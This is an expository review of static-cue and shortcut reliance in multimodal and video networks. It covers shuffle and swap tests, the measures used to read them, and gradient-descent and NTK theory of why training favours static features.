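# Reliance on static cues in multimodal neural networks, and how shuffling time and swapping content reveal it

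## Static cues, dynamic cues and shortcuts

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of signal, usually some mix of video, sound and text, and computes a single output from them. In sentiment analysis, a standard use, the network receives a short clip of a person talking and outputs a score for how positive or negative the person's opinion is. Suppose the clip shows a film reviewer who says "it was fine" after a long pause, in a voice that trails off. Most listeners would infer from the pause and the trailing voice that the reviewer disliked the film. A trained network might also score the clip as negative, but only because the voice resembles that of a reviewer whose clips in the training data were nearly all negative. The score would be correct for this clip, but the network will probably be wrong when that reviewer likes a film.

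In *Select-Additive Learning* (2016), Wang, Meghawat and colleagues gave the example of a small dataset in which everyone who wears glasses happens to be negative. A classifier trained on it can learn that glasses mean negative sentiment. They then checked a real dataset, MOSI, which holds 2,199 utterances cut from 93 YouTube videos of movie reviews. A chi-square test rejected the hypothesis that sentiment is independent of the speaker, with a p-value of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Such a small value is less surprising given that each video has one speaker, and a person reviewing a film mostly has one opinion of it. Still, it means that knowing the speaker helps to predict the label in MOSI. The usual tests of the time were poorly suited to showing whether a given network exploits this, because most research in the field used datasets with the same speakers in the training and test data, according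 to *Benchmarking Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2017).

### What stays the same and what changes

A static factor is information that stays the same through a clip. A dynamic factor is information carried by change or order over time. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video of a person smiling, in which the person's identity is static and the facial expression is dynamic. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes one voice or instrument from another at the same pitch and loudness, is a typical static factor in sound. Much of the prosody of speech, meaning its pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses, is dynamic. In text, the topic of a review is static, and the sequence of events or opinions is dynamic. "I hated it and then I loved it" and "I loved it and then I hated it" have the same words and topic, but the opinions come in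 a different order.

Static factors include more than the speaker. *Disentangled Speech Representation Learning for One-Shot Cross-lingual Voice Conversion Using β-VAE* (2022) points out that background noise is also mostly constant through a recording, so a method that separates constant from changing information may not isolate the speaker. Static factors can help with prediction only if they differ between clips, so the same hum in every recording would be no help. *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (2021) makes variation between clips part of its definition of a static component.

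The distinction between static and dynamic information is unclear in several cases, some of which arise from how the terms are defined. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) defines static information as what arises from single frames, and dynamic information as what arises from considering several frames together. This usually agrees with the definition of static information as what stays constant throughout a clip. But a smile that comes and goes is visible in a single frame, so it is static by the first definition and dynamic by the second. The opposite is true of a wheel turning at a steady speed, because its motion is constant but can't be seen in any single frame. The difference matters for experiments because shuffling a clip's frames destroys the rotation but leaves every smiling frame intact.

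Shape is also hard to classify as static or dynamic. A single frame usually shows an object's outline, but motion shows it too, and an animal too well camouflaged to see in a still picture can become visible when it moves. Kowal and colleagues treat shape as a confounder because perceiving an object's motion also reveals something about its boundary, so no procedure can fully separate shape from motion. They also prefer the term "dynamic" to "motion" because a stationary flashing light changes over time without moving.

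A speaker's average pitch is static over a sentence, while the contour, the way pitch rises and falls, is dynamic. Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data*, compare variation within an utterance with variation between utterances, which makes being static a matter of degree. Pitch and volume vary less within an utterance than between utterances, while the speech sounds themselves vary about as much within as between.

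Whether a cue is static also depends on how long the clip is. Hsu and colleagues place the recording channel at the level of the session, the speaker at the level of the utterance, and the linguistic content at the level of short segments. Their segments last 200 milliseconds, roughly a syllable, and over that span a vowel may hardly change. Over an hour of conversation, even the speaker changes. The same cue can therefore count as static in one experiment and dynamic in another that cuts the same recording into clips of a different length.

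Dividing cues into static and dynamic is a simplification. Barami and colleagues split identity into factors such as age and sex, and facial dynamics into smile intensity, head movement and speed. A network could depend heavily on one static factor and ignore the others.

### From clip to prediction

Before a network can combine video, sound and text, it has to turn each into numbers, called a representation, using a component called an encoder. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large recent model does this. For sound, the system computes the strength of different frequencies in 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds, and an audio encoder compresses the result to one list of numbers for about every 160 milliseconds. For video, it passes sampled frames through a vision encoder. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.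 The model interleaves the audio and video pieces in one long sequence, with timestamps in seconds so that it can learn when each event happened.

Many smaller systems also pool over time, which means that they replace a run of representations with a single summary, often the average. Averaging treats static and dynamic information very differently. Suppose the representation at moment $t$ is $h_t = s + d_t$, where $s$ is a part that stays the same and $d_t$ is a part that changes. Over $T$ moments the average is

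$$\bar{h} = s + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t.$$

Averaging over time preserves the static part and reduces the dynamic part to its mean. If $d_t$ measures how far pitch is above or below the speaker's norm, for example, a rise and an equal fall cancel out. The order of the moments does not affect the result.

Real systems are usually less crude. An encoder can mix information across moments before pooling, so $h_t$ may already contain something like "pitch is rising here", which can survive the average. How much order is lost therefore depends on where the pooling happens. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues, 2026) presents a sentiment model that pools early. It averages the incoming audio and visual features within short segments, adds a signal marking each segment's position, and then runs a separate encoder for each channel. The encoders can still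 use the order of the segments, but not the order of events within a segment, because the averaging has already removed it.

Fusion is the step that combines the channels. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) defines early and late fusion for images and text. In early fusion, the system concatenates the two representations, $[z^{\text{img}}; z^{\text{text}}]$, and one classifier works on the result. *Large Multimodal Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares this to "combining ingredients before cooking". In late fusion, each channel has its own classifier, and a final classifier receives only the class probabilities they produce. The sentiment model of Filippakopoulos and colleagues is one of the more elaborate intermediate schemes. It feeds the audio and visual representations into a language model through dedicated pathways, and lets all of them interact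 freely only at the last step.

The choice of fusion affects how well a network can discount a misleading cue. Under late fusion, if the audio classifier outputs "80% negative", the final classifier can't distinguish a score based on a hesitation from one based on the speaker's timbre. Early fusion keeps more of this detail, but the network may not learn to use it well.

A more basic limit is that some dynamic information never reaches the network. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEncoder*, note that prevailing audio-visual models sample video at one or two frames per second but process audio at 25 steps per second. On Diving48, a dataset for telling types of dive apart, they report 4.94% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded, and 6.86% for Qwen3.5-Omni, which they call near-random. A smaller Qwen model trained directly on the task reached only 25.7%. Their own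 encoder, which processes 25 frames per second, reached 90.8%.

Bai and colleagues blame the sparse, frame-by-frame encoding. That is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the frame rate. They started their encoder from the pretrained weights of V-JEPA 2, a video network, and a version of V-JEPA 2 scores 86.0% in the same table, so much of the gain could come from that pretraining. However a network was trained, a somersault that happens between two sampled frames can't influence its prediction, so a model may rely on static factors because it received little else.

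### What makes a cue a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify them by location.

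At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on new pictures from the same source can't distinguish these rules, because all three still give the right answer, though it does catch overfitting, where a rule works only on the training examples. Distinguishing them requires a shifted test, which breaks or reverses a correlation present in training. Randomising the size of the shapes makes the pixel-counting rule fail, and moving them makes the location rule fail.

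The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not at the beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate.

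Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025) show in *TRoVe* that the video model VideoCLIP-XL relies on the presence of trees when it assigns the label "climbing tree", and that it makes systematic errors on clips of people swinging on something when trees are in view.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how data is sampled. Waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so that correlation exists in the world. If a photographer's signature shows up only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. The tree behind the tree climber is an example of the first kind, and the reviewer who is always negative is mostly an example of the second. Recording more reviewers should therefore weaken the link between any one voice and negative sentiment,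 but collecting more ordinary footage will not remove the link between trees and tree climbing. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

Training doesn't rule these opportunities out. It rewards a network for matching labels, and nothing in the labels specifies which features to use.

Whether a static cue is a shortcut depends on the cue and on where people use the model, so examining the network alone is not enough to tell. A network that labels a clip "skiing" because it contains a snowy slope is using a static cue. If the job is to sort people's holiday videos, the slope is fair evidence, because most people skiing are on snow. The cue becomes a shortcut if the same network has to tell skiers from snowboarders, or to recognise skiing on a dry slope in summer.

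Others define spurious correlations differently. *Navigating Shortcuts* counts a correlation as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way, so the snowy slope would probably count as spurious even where it works. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that researchers objected to correlations on four grounds: that the cue is irrelevant to the task, that it fails to generalise, that a human wouldn't use it, or that using it does harm. In their example of a correlation that is useful but not causal, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so a model could predict one from the other fairly well.

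A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people mean to use the model. This definition is the most useful one for studying brittle predictions, because brittleness is a failure to generalise. It leaves out some legitimate complaints. For example, a network that judged sentiment by accent might predict well everywhere and still be unfair.

Showing that a network relies on a static cue is therefore not enough to show that the cue is a shortcut. Varma and colleagues account for this by scoring harm and reliance separately. To measure harm, they take clips of one class and subtract the model's accuracy on clips with a static feature from its accuracy on clips without it. To measure reliance, they take frames containing the feature from clips the model got wrong, repeat each frame to fill a whole clip, and check how confidently the model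 gives the same wrong label. Nothing moves in such a clip, so high confidence suggests that the still image was enough to produce the error.

### The claim that static context dominates

Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal-Spatial Decouple Before Act* that the decisive evidence in sentiment analysis is often in sparse temporal patterns, such as bursts of prosody, hesitations and micro-expressions (very brief facial movements). Static context, such as identity, timbre and the overall polarity of a sentence, is abundant. In their account, when a network encodes both in one mixed representation, "high variance static components" tend to dominate training, which weakens the temporal signal and makes predictions brittle. They propose a network that separates temporal from static information before fusion.

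The claim is plausible and would explain the film reviewer. But a static factor by definition hardly varies within a clip, so "high variance" has to mean variance between clips. Variance alone also isn't enough for the network to exploit. Speakers' shirts vary widely in colour, but that helps predict sentiment only if colour correlates with the labels. Sentence-level polarity, meaning whether a sentence is positive or negative, doesn't fit well beside identity and timbre. It is very close to what the network is supposed to predict, so relying on it will often be correct.

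Meng and colleagues also give little support for their statement that static context dominates optimisation. They cite a paper on real-time image segmentation, which divides a picture into labelled regions. They say they diagnose the problem by shuffling time order and swapping static content, but they report no measurements from this.

So the claim could be partly right. Static cues might dominate training but do little harm, as in the ski slope example. Or predictions might be brittle because the network received too few frames to capture the movement. The following sections review the evidence on each part of the claim.

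## How shuffles and swaps are built and read

One way to test whether a network depends on static factors is to change only those factors and see whether the output changes. Meng and colleagues call their two perturbations the temporal shuffle and the static swap. Both are simple in principle, but an edit rarely changes only one thing, and a drop in accuracy can have several causes.

### Clips as pairs of factors

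Write a clip as a pair $(s, d)$, where $s$ is the static factor and $d = (d_1, \dots, d_T)$ is the dynamic factor at each of the clip's $T$ moments. For the film reviewer, $s$ includes the face, the timbre and the room, and $d$ includes the pause and the trailing voice. The perturbations are operations on this pair:

- A temporal shuffle puts the moments in a random order $\pi$, which gives $(s, (d_{\pi(1)}, \dots, d_{\pi(T)}))$.
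- A reversal puts them in the opposite order, $(s, (d_T, \dots, d_1))$.
- Freezing copies a single moment $k$ over the whole clip, $(s, (d_k, \dots, d_k))$.
- A static swap brings in the static factor of another clip, $(s', d)$.

The general name "factor swap" also covers the opposite exchange, $(s, d')$, which keeps the reviewer and the room but takes the movement from another clip.

Freezing a clip removes the order of its frames and also anything visible only in the other frames. If a violin comes into view halfway through a clip and the frozen frame is from the start, accuracy may fall because the violin is missing, whether or not the network uses movement. Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019), in *Only Time Can Tell*, preferred shuffling for this reason. Shuffling keeps every frame, but it adds new jumps between them. Reversal changes less, since neighbouring frames stay next to each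 other and only the direction of change flips. A network that detects how much movement there is, but not its direction, could therefore be just as accurate on reversed clips and still do badly on shuffled ones.

The effect of shuffling audio depends heavily on the length of the pieces. Reordering two-second pieces of speech leaves most words intact, while reordering 50-millisecond pieces destroys both the words and the prosody.

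"Shuffling" sometimes means exchanging whole video or audio streams between examples, as in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), so that a question about one clip comes with the soundtrack of another. This exchanges both $s$ and $d$ within a channel, so it measures modality reliance. The models in that paper lost more accuracy with the wrong video than with the wrong audio, but this doesn't show whether they were using the movement in the video or the scenery.

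### Images whose shape and texture disagree

The best-known precedent for the static swap is an experiment on still images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard networks for images, recognise objects by their shape or their texture. When they removed texture by showing silhouettes and line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. This result was hard to interpret because networks trained on photographs often do badly on anything that doesn't look like a photograph.

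They therefore made images in which the two cues point to different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the textures of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures into 1,280 test images from 16 categories. All four networks in the main test had classified every source picture correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had already recognised the cat in the original picture.

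People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

That omission matters a lot, judging by the figures in Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They averaged results over many CNNs on the same images. When the networks could give any label, 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. When only a preselected set of labels counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape therefore accounts for about 16% of the matching answers with any label allowed, and 40% with the preselected set. Kim and colleagues add that a ratio doesn't show how strongly a network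 responds to either cue, since 8% shape and 2% texture give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. Style transfer also doesn't separate the cues well. Some of the shape leaks into the texture, and a keyboard covered in elephant skin may no longer be recognisable as a keyboard.

Another approach is to remove one cue at a time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. But shuffling might do more damage to the image than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, used a fixed set of handcrafted image features to estimate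 how much harder each edit makes it to tell categories apart, then compared edits that did equal damage by this measure. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to distorted shape, which suggests that they rely more on texture. This comparison assumes that the features measure damage fairly, and it doesn't exactly repeat the earlier test because it also replaced the shuffled grid with a smoother distortion.

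The disagreement arises partly because the tests measure different things. A static swap is a conflict test, which shows which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. A temporal shuffle is a removal test, which shows how much accuracy depends on a cue. A network could follow texture whenever cues conflict and still be accurate without it, so the two tests can give different results for the same video network and both be correct.

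### Ways to make a swap

For video, the most direct method is to cut a person out of one clip and paste them into another. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, automated this in their Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT). A segmentation model marks the person's pixels in each frame. An inpainting model erases whoever is in a second video and fills the hole with plausible background. The toolkit then pastes the first person on top. Chung and colleagues used only clips in which the person covers between 5% and 50% of every frame, which left 5,631 of the 19,877 validation videos in Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions.

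The result is only roughly $(s', d)$. The person keeps their clothing and build, so part of the old static factor remains. For example, a skier pasted into a kitchen still wears a ski suit. HAT treats held objects as background, so someone drinking coffee loses the mug. The result also includes anything that moves in the new background.

Restyling changes the texture or palette of every frame, as in the shape and texture test. It leaves no cut edges, but if the method processes each frame separately, the new texture can flicker, which adds a change over time.

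For speech, voice conversion resynthesises a recording in another speaker's voice and is meant to keep the words and their timing. If the converter also flattens the pitch contour or shortens a hesitation, it changes $d$ as well as $s$. This would be a serious flaw in sentiment analysis, where the hesitation may be the evidence the network is supposed to use.

A swap can also take place inside a network that encodes static and dynamic information separately. Barami and colleagues exchange parts of the codes of two clips, decode the result into a new clip, and have a classifier or a vision-language model check which factors changed. The static swap of Meng and colleagues replaces the network's internal summary of static content. They use it during training to penalise the network for giving a corrupted factor a high weight. An internal swap isolates a factor only as well as the network separates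 the codes. *DiffSDA* (2025) describes a failed case in which the static code absorbed or suppressed the changes over time. The swap preserved identity, but action recognition fell towards chance.

Researchers can avoid editing by finding real videos with unusual combinations of action and scene. In *DEVIAS*, Bae, Ahn and colleagues (2023) re-sorted a dataset labelled for both, so that some test clips showed pairs missing from the training data, such as walking a dog in a snowfield. These clips have no editing artefacts, but they also have no matching originals for comparison. A clip of a dog in the snow also differs from one of a dog on the grass in the animal, the camera and the light, so only averages over many clips are informative.

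### Measures

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original clips minus accuracy on the perturbed ones. It can hide a lot. If a static swap turns 100 correct answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers changed. The share of changed answers catches this:

$$\text{changed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\right],$$

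where $f(x_i)$ is the network's answer for clip $i$, $x_i'$ is the perturbed clip, and the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they don't. This measure needs no correct labels.

Counting answers still misses smaller effects. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure how far the score of the original answer falls when they remove a cue from an image, and note that a cue can substantially affect the score without changing the final label. When the output is a number, as in sentiment analysis, the average size of its change also captures these smaller effects.

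For clips with swapped backgrounds, Chung and colleagues define two measures. Suppose the person comes from a clip of class A and the background from a clip of class B. Swap Human Accuracy is the share of clips for which the network answers A, and Swap Background Error is the share for which it answers B. They also test clips with only one of the two parts. In background-only clips the inpainting model has erased the person, and in human-only clips the person appears against a plain colour. They divide accuracy on each by accuracy on the originals:

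$$\text{BOR} = \frac{\text{background-only accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}, \qquad \text{HOR} = \frac{\text{human-only accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

A network that gets 75% of the original clips right and 54% of the background-only clips has a Background-Only Ratio (BOR) of 0.72. The BOR and the corresponding ratio for person-only clips can add up to more than 1. If the person alone and the background alone were each enough to identify every action, both ratios would be 1. A BOR of 0.72 therefore doesn't mean that 72% of the network's accuracy comes from the background.

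Another problem with the Human-Only Ratio (HOR) is that a low value may mean only that the clips look strange to the network, since real videos don't show people against a flat colour. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) suspected this in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, when a change to their method worsened the ratio but improved some of the other measures.

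### A worked example

Suppose a network labels 1,000 clips with swapped backgrounds. Its answer matches the movement in 300 clips, the background in 500, and neither in 200. Swap Human Accuracy is then 30% of all clips, and Swap Background Error is 50%. Background answers make up a larger share of the network's errors, about 71% (500 of 700).

Both figures are correct, but recent papers differ on which one they call Swap Background Error. Kobayashi and colleagues describe it as a percentage of the wrong predictions, which would be 71% here. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, describe it as a fraction of all the videos, which would be 50%. The original paper by Chung and colleagues supports the second reading. It defines the measure as how often the network predicts the background class, and it discusses the results as a percentage of the validation videos. Kobayashi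 and colleagues took the measure from that paper, so their numbers may follow the original formula despite their different description.

To convert, divide the share of all clips by one minus Swap Human Accuracy. The choice can even reverse a ranking, as a second invented network shows:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the movement | 300 | 600 |
| Answers that follow the background | 500 | 300 |
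| Answers that follow neither | 200 | 100 |
| Background answers as a share of all clips | 50% | 30% |
| Background answers as a share of errors | 71% | 75% |

Network 2 is clearly less dependent on the background. It looks slightly worse in the last row only because it makes so few other mistakes. The share of all clips is better for comparing networks, ideally reported next to Swap Human Accuracy so readers can work out how many answers matched neither the human nor the background.

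### Why a swap is easier to interpret than a shuffle

After a static swap, the static cues and the action point to different answers. If a network labels a clip of a person playing the violin on an ice rink as "ice skating", that answer fairly clearly came from the rink. Shuffling a clip doesn't introduce a second answer, so the test shows only whether accuracy falls, and either result has more than one explanation.

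If accuracy doesn't fall after shuffling, the network may be unable to use order, or it may not need order on these clips because the scenery is enough to identify the action. If accuracy does fall, the network may have been using the order, or the jumps between frames may have disrupted its processing. Reversal can be easier to interpret, because some actions have an opposite. For example, a clip of someone opening a door, played backwards, shows someone closing it. Whether the network's answer changes from "opening" to "closing" shows whether it is using the direction of movement.

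A swap has an advantage only if the new static factor predicts a particular output. A kitchen suggests cooking, but a voice does not by itself suggest a sentiment. If the new voice belongs to someone in the training data, the average label of that person's training clips can serve as the rival prediction, and the swap tests whether the network's scores move towards it. If the voice is new to the network, the swap can show only whether the output changes.

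### Conditions for a valid reading

The perturbation should change only the factor under test. Few edits manage this, so it helps to measure the side effects. Burgert and colleagues measured them for their smoothing filter, which they chose because it gave the best balance of the methods they compared. The filter roughly halved their measure of texture but also cut their measure of shape by a fifth. Wang and Lu discard image pairs in which the removal failed, left conspicuous traces or substantially changed other content. For a converted voice, the equivalent would be to check that the pauses and pitch contour remain.

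A test also needs a control, an edit of the same kind and size that leaves the tested information in place. For backgrounds, the usual control is to paste the person or object onto a different background from the same class. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) did this with still images. One network scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% with new backgrounds from the correct class, and 76.3% with backgrounds from random classes. About 14 of the 20 points lost with random backgrounds therefore had nothing to do with the background's class, and only the other 6 can count as evidence that the network was relying on it. HAT also includes a same-class swap. For voices, a reasonable control is to run a recording through the converter and back into the speaker's own voice.

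Without a control, a test on frozen clips can overstate how much a network relies on motion. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tested C3D, a video network of the time, on UCF101, a set of 101 human actions. Its accuracy was 79% on normal clips and 54% on clips made of one repeated frame. They then trained a generator, without access to the action labels, to turn a single frame into a moving clip, and picked the frame that made the network most confident. The gap shrank from 25 points to 6, so most of the original drop came from the unnatural stillness and the choice of frame. Huang and colleagues treat the remaining 6 points as an upper limit on the effect of motion. That seems a little too strong, because the generator adds plausible movement and the network may be using it. The 6 points are better read as the accuracy gained from the clip's real movement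 over movement guessed from one frame.

Chance affects these scores most when there are few possible answers. Zhou and colleagues tested the same action-recognition network with all 400 Kinetics labels and again with five options per clip, which included the human's action and the background's. With five options, the share of answers matching the human's action (Swap Human Accuracy) rose from 11.7% to 35.8%, and the share matching the background's (Swap Background Error) rose from 26.2% to 55.4%, because answers that matched neither fell from 62% to 9%. Random guessing among five options would give 20% on both measures.

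In the worked example with five options, the 200 answers that followed neither the movement nor the background are spread over three options, or about 67 each. If the network guesses evenly, about 67 of its movement answers and 67 of its background answers were also guesses, which leaves 233 for movement and 433 for background. With 400 labels, the same correction is less than one clip. But networks often don't guess evenly. One that answers "playing football" whenever it is unsure will seem to rely on the background in every clip set on a football pitch. It is safer to subtract the rate at which the network gives that answer on other backgrounds.

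Finally, the task has to require the factor. Recognising "playing the trumpet" equally well from shuffled frames is not a flaw in a network, because a person could do the same. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues used people to find the actions for which order matters. They kept classes that people recognised more than 70% of the time in normal clips, and whose recognition fell by more than 40 points (60 in one of the two datasets) when the frames were out of order. They also included classes that people often confused with these, for a total of 50 classes out of 574. To keep viewers from seeing false motion, they showed successive frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, a safeguard that is missing when a network is given an ordinary shuffled clip.

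The equivalent check for swaps is whether people can still name the action. If they can't tell that someone is drinking coffee once the mug is gone, a network that relies on the background is making a reasonable guess. The background also has to be informative. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a clarinet player's background never led the image model CLIP to answer "playing clarinet", which they attribute to people playing the clarinet in many kinds of places.

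## Theory of why training favours static cues

Shuffles and swaps can show that a network relies on a static factor, but they don't explain why training led to this. Meng and colleagues blame "high variance static components", which can only mean variance between clips. If $x_{i,t}$ is a feature of clip $i$ at moment $t$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the clip, the total variance splits into two parts:

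$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{x}_i) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[\mathrm{Var}_t(x_{i,t})\right].$$

A cue's variance is the sum of its variance between clips and its variance within them. Timbre has almost no variance within clips, while pitch measured relative to the speaker's norm has nearly all of its variance there.

A network can detect timbre from a short piece of a recording. Pitch contours also differ between clips, but the network has to compute them from the pitch at several moments.

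### The effect of averaging

Averaging over time favours the static part of a representation, by an amount that depends on how the dynamic part varies. Suppose $s$ and $d_t$ are independent, each has variance 1, and $d_t$ is also independent from frame to frame. For a clip of 16 frames,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{h}) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{T} = 1 + \frac{1}{16}.$$

After averaging, the static part has 16 times the variance of the dynamic part. The gap is wider for a cue that appears only briefly. If a micro-expression appears in one known frame out of 16, with variance 1 in that frame and zero in the others, its variance in the average is 1/256.

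Real frames are not independent, so averaging them usually preserves more of the dynamic part than it would if they were. If neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 again for each further frame between them, the average keeps about 61% of the dynamic variance.

Features that depend on frame order can reverse the static factors' advantage. Subtracting the first frame from the last gives $h_T - h_1 = d_T - d_1$, which has variance 2 in the independent case and contains no static part. Static factors therefore have the larger variance only in some representations, and a network that computes changes between frames before it pools may not produce one of these.

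### Why gradient descent fits large variances first

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A linear model is enough to show why variance matters. Let the inputs $x_i$ be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance $\lambda_i$. Let the label be $y = \sum_i w_i^* x_i$ plus noise, and the prediction $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Descending on half the mean squared error, in small steps with learning rate $\eta$, gives

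$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \eta \lambda_i (w_i^* - w_i).$$

If the weights start at zero, the remaining error in each one is

$$w_i^* - w_i(t) = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\, w_i^*.$$

If two inputs have variances 9 and 1, then at $\eta t = 0.25$ the model has fitted $1 - e^{-2.25}$, or about 89%, of the first weight and $1 - e^{-0.25}$, or about 22%, of the second. With the variances from the averaging example, 1 and 1/16, the model has fitted 95% of the static weight at $\eta t = 3$ but only 17% of the dynamic weight.

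In this simple model, the static cue's advantage is temporary, because both weights reach their targets with enough training. Rescaling the inputs to equal variance removes the difference in learning speed. Learning speed can explain reliance on static cues in a network whose training stopped early, but reliance that persists after long training must have an additional cause.

### Clusters and the neural tangent kernel

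The same derivation covers some nonlinear networks. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In the limit of very wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training. The error then splits into independent directions $v_i$, the kernel's eigenvectors, and each shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

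$$\langle v_i, y - f \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t} \langle v_i, y \rangle.$$

For a continuous distribution of inputs, the eigenvectors become eigenfunctions. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) asked which eigenfunctions correspond to shortcuts in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They modelled the training data as a mixture of Gaussian clusters, where the shortcut agrees with the label in the large clusters and conflicts with it in the small ones. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. This variance is between examples in the same cluster, such as clips with the same kind of background, not within a single clip.

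For a linear network whose cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster $k$ is

$$\lambda_k = \sum_j \pi_j \sigma_j^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every direction. If the centres are about equally far from the origin, the network therefore learns the direction of the largest cluster first. After training with squared error, the size of the weight on each direction is

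$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_j \pi_j \sigma_j^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose one cluster holds 90% of the examples and another 10%, with both centres at distance 1. If the variance within clusters is 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, almost equal. Each weight adds noise to the prediction for every example, because every cluster varies along its direction, but it helps only the examples in its own cluster. Minimising the average error therefore shrinks the small cluster's weight most. More training doesn't remove this imbalance, because these weights already give the lowest squared error a linear network can reach on this distribution.

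The usual cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding a network for larger margins, meaning more confident correct answers. Other researchers had attributed shortcut learning to this reward, but it can't be the only cause. Lim and colleagues show that networks still prefer shortcuts when trained with squared error, and also when a strong penalty keeps their outputs small.

Lim and colleagues' evidence from a larger network is weaker. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on Waterbirds, where 95% of training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. Its test predictions matched a "shortcut label" about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. On a hair-colour task, the figures were 95.3% and 95.1%. These gaps are small, and they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own test predictions, so a slightly better match is unsurprising.

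They also found that pretraining can reverse the result. In a set of cat and dog pictures, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, but one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal than on its colour. Since many multimodal models start from pretrained encoders, a theory that assumes training from scratch may overstate how much they rely on static cues.

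The cue that a network learns first also does not always dominate in the end. In another run, on Waterbirds with smaller birds, the network first classified every bird as a landbird, since most of them were. Early on, it learned to follow the true label faster than the background, but its final test predictions were closer to the background.

### Predictivity and availability

Frequency is only one reason a cue may be easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that the feature alone gives the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by amplifying a feature (scaling it up or repeating it) and by nesting it (passing it through random nonlinear layers that a network has to undo).

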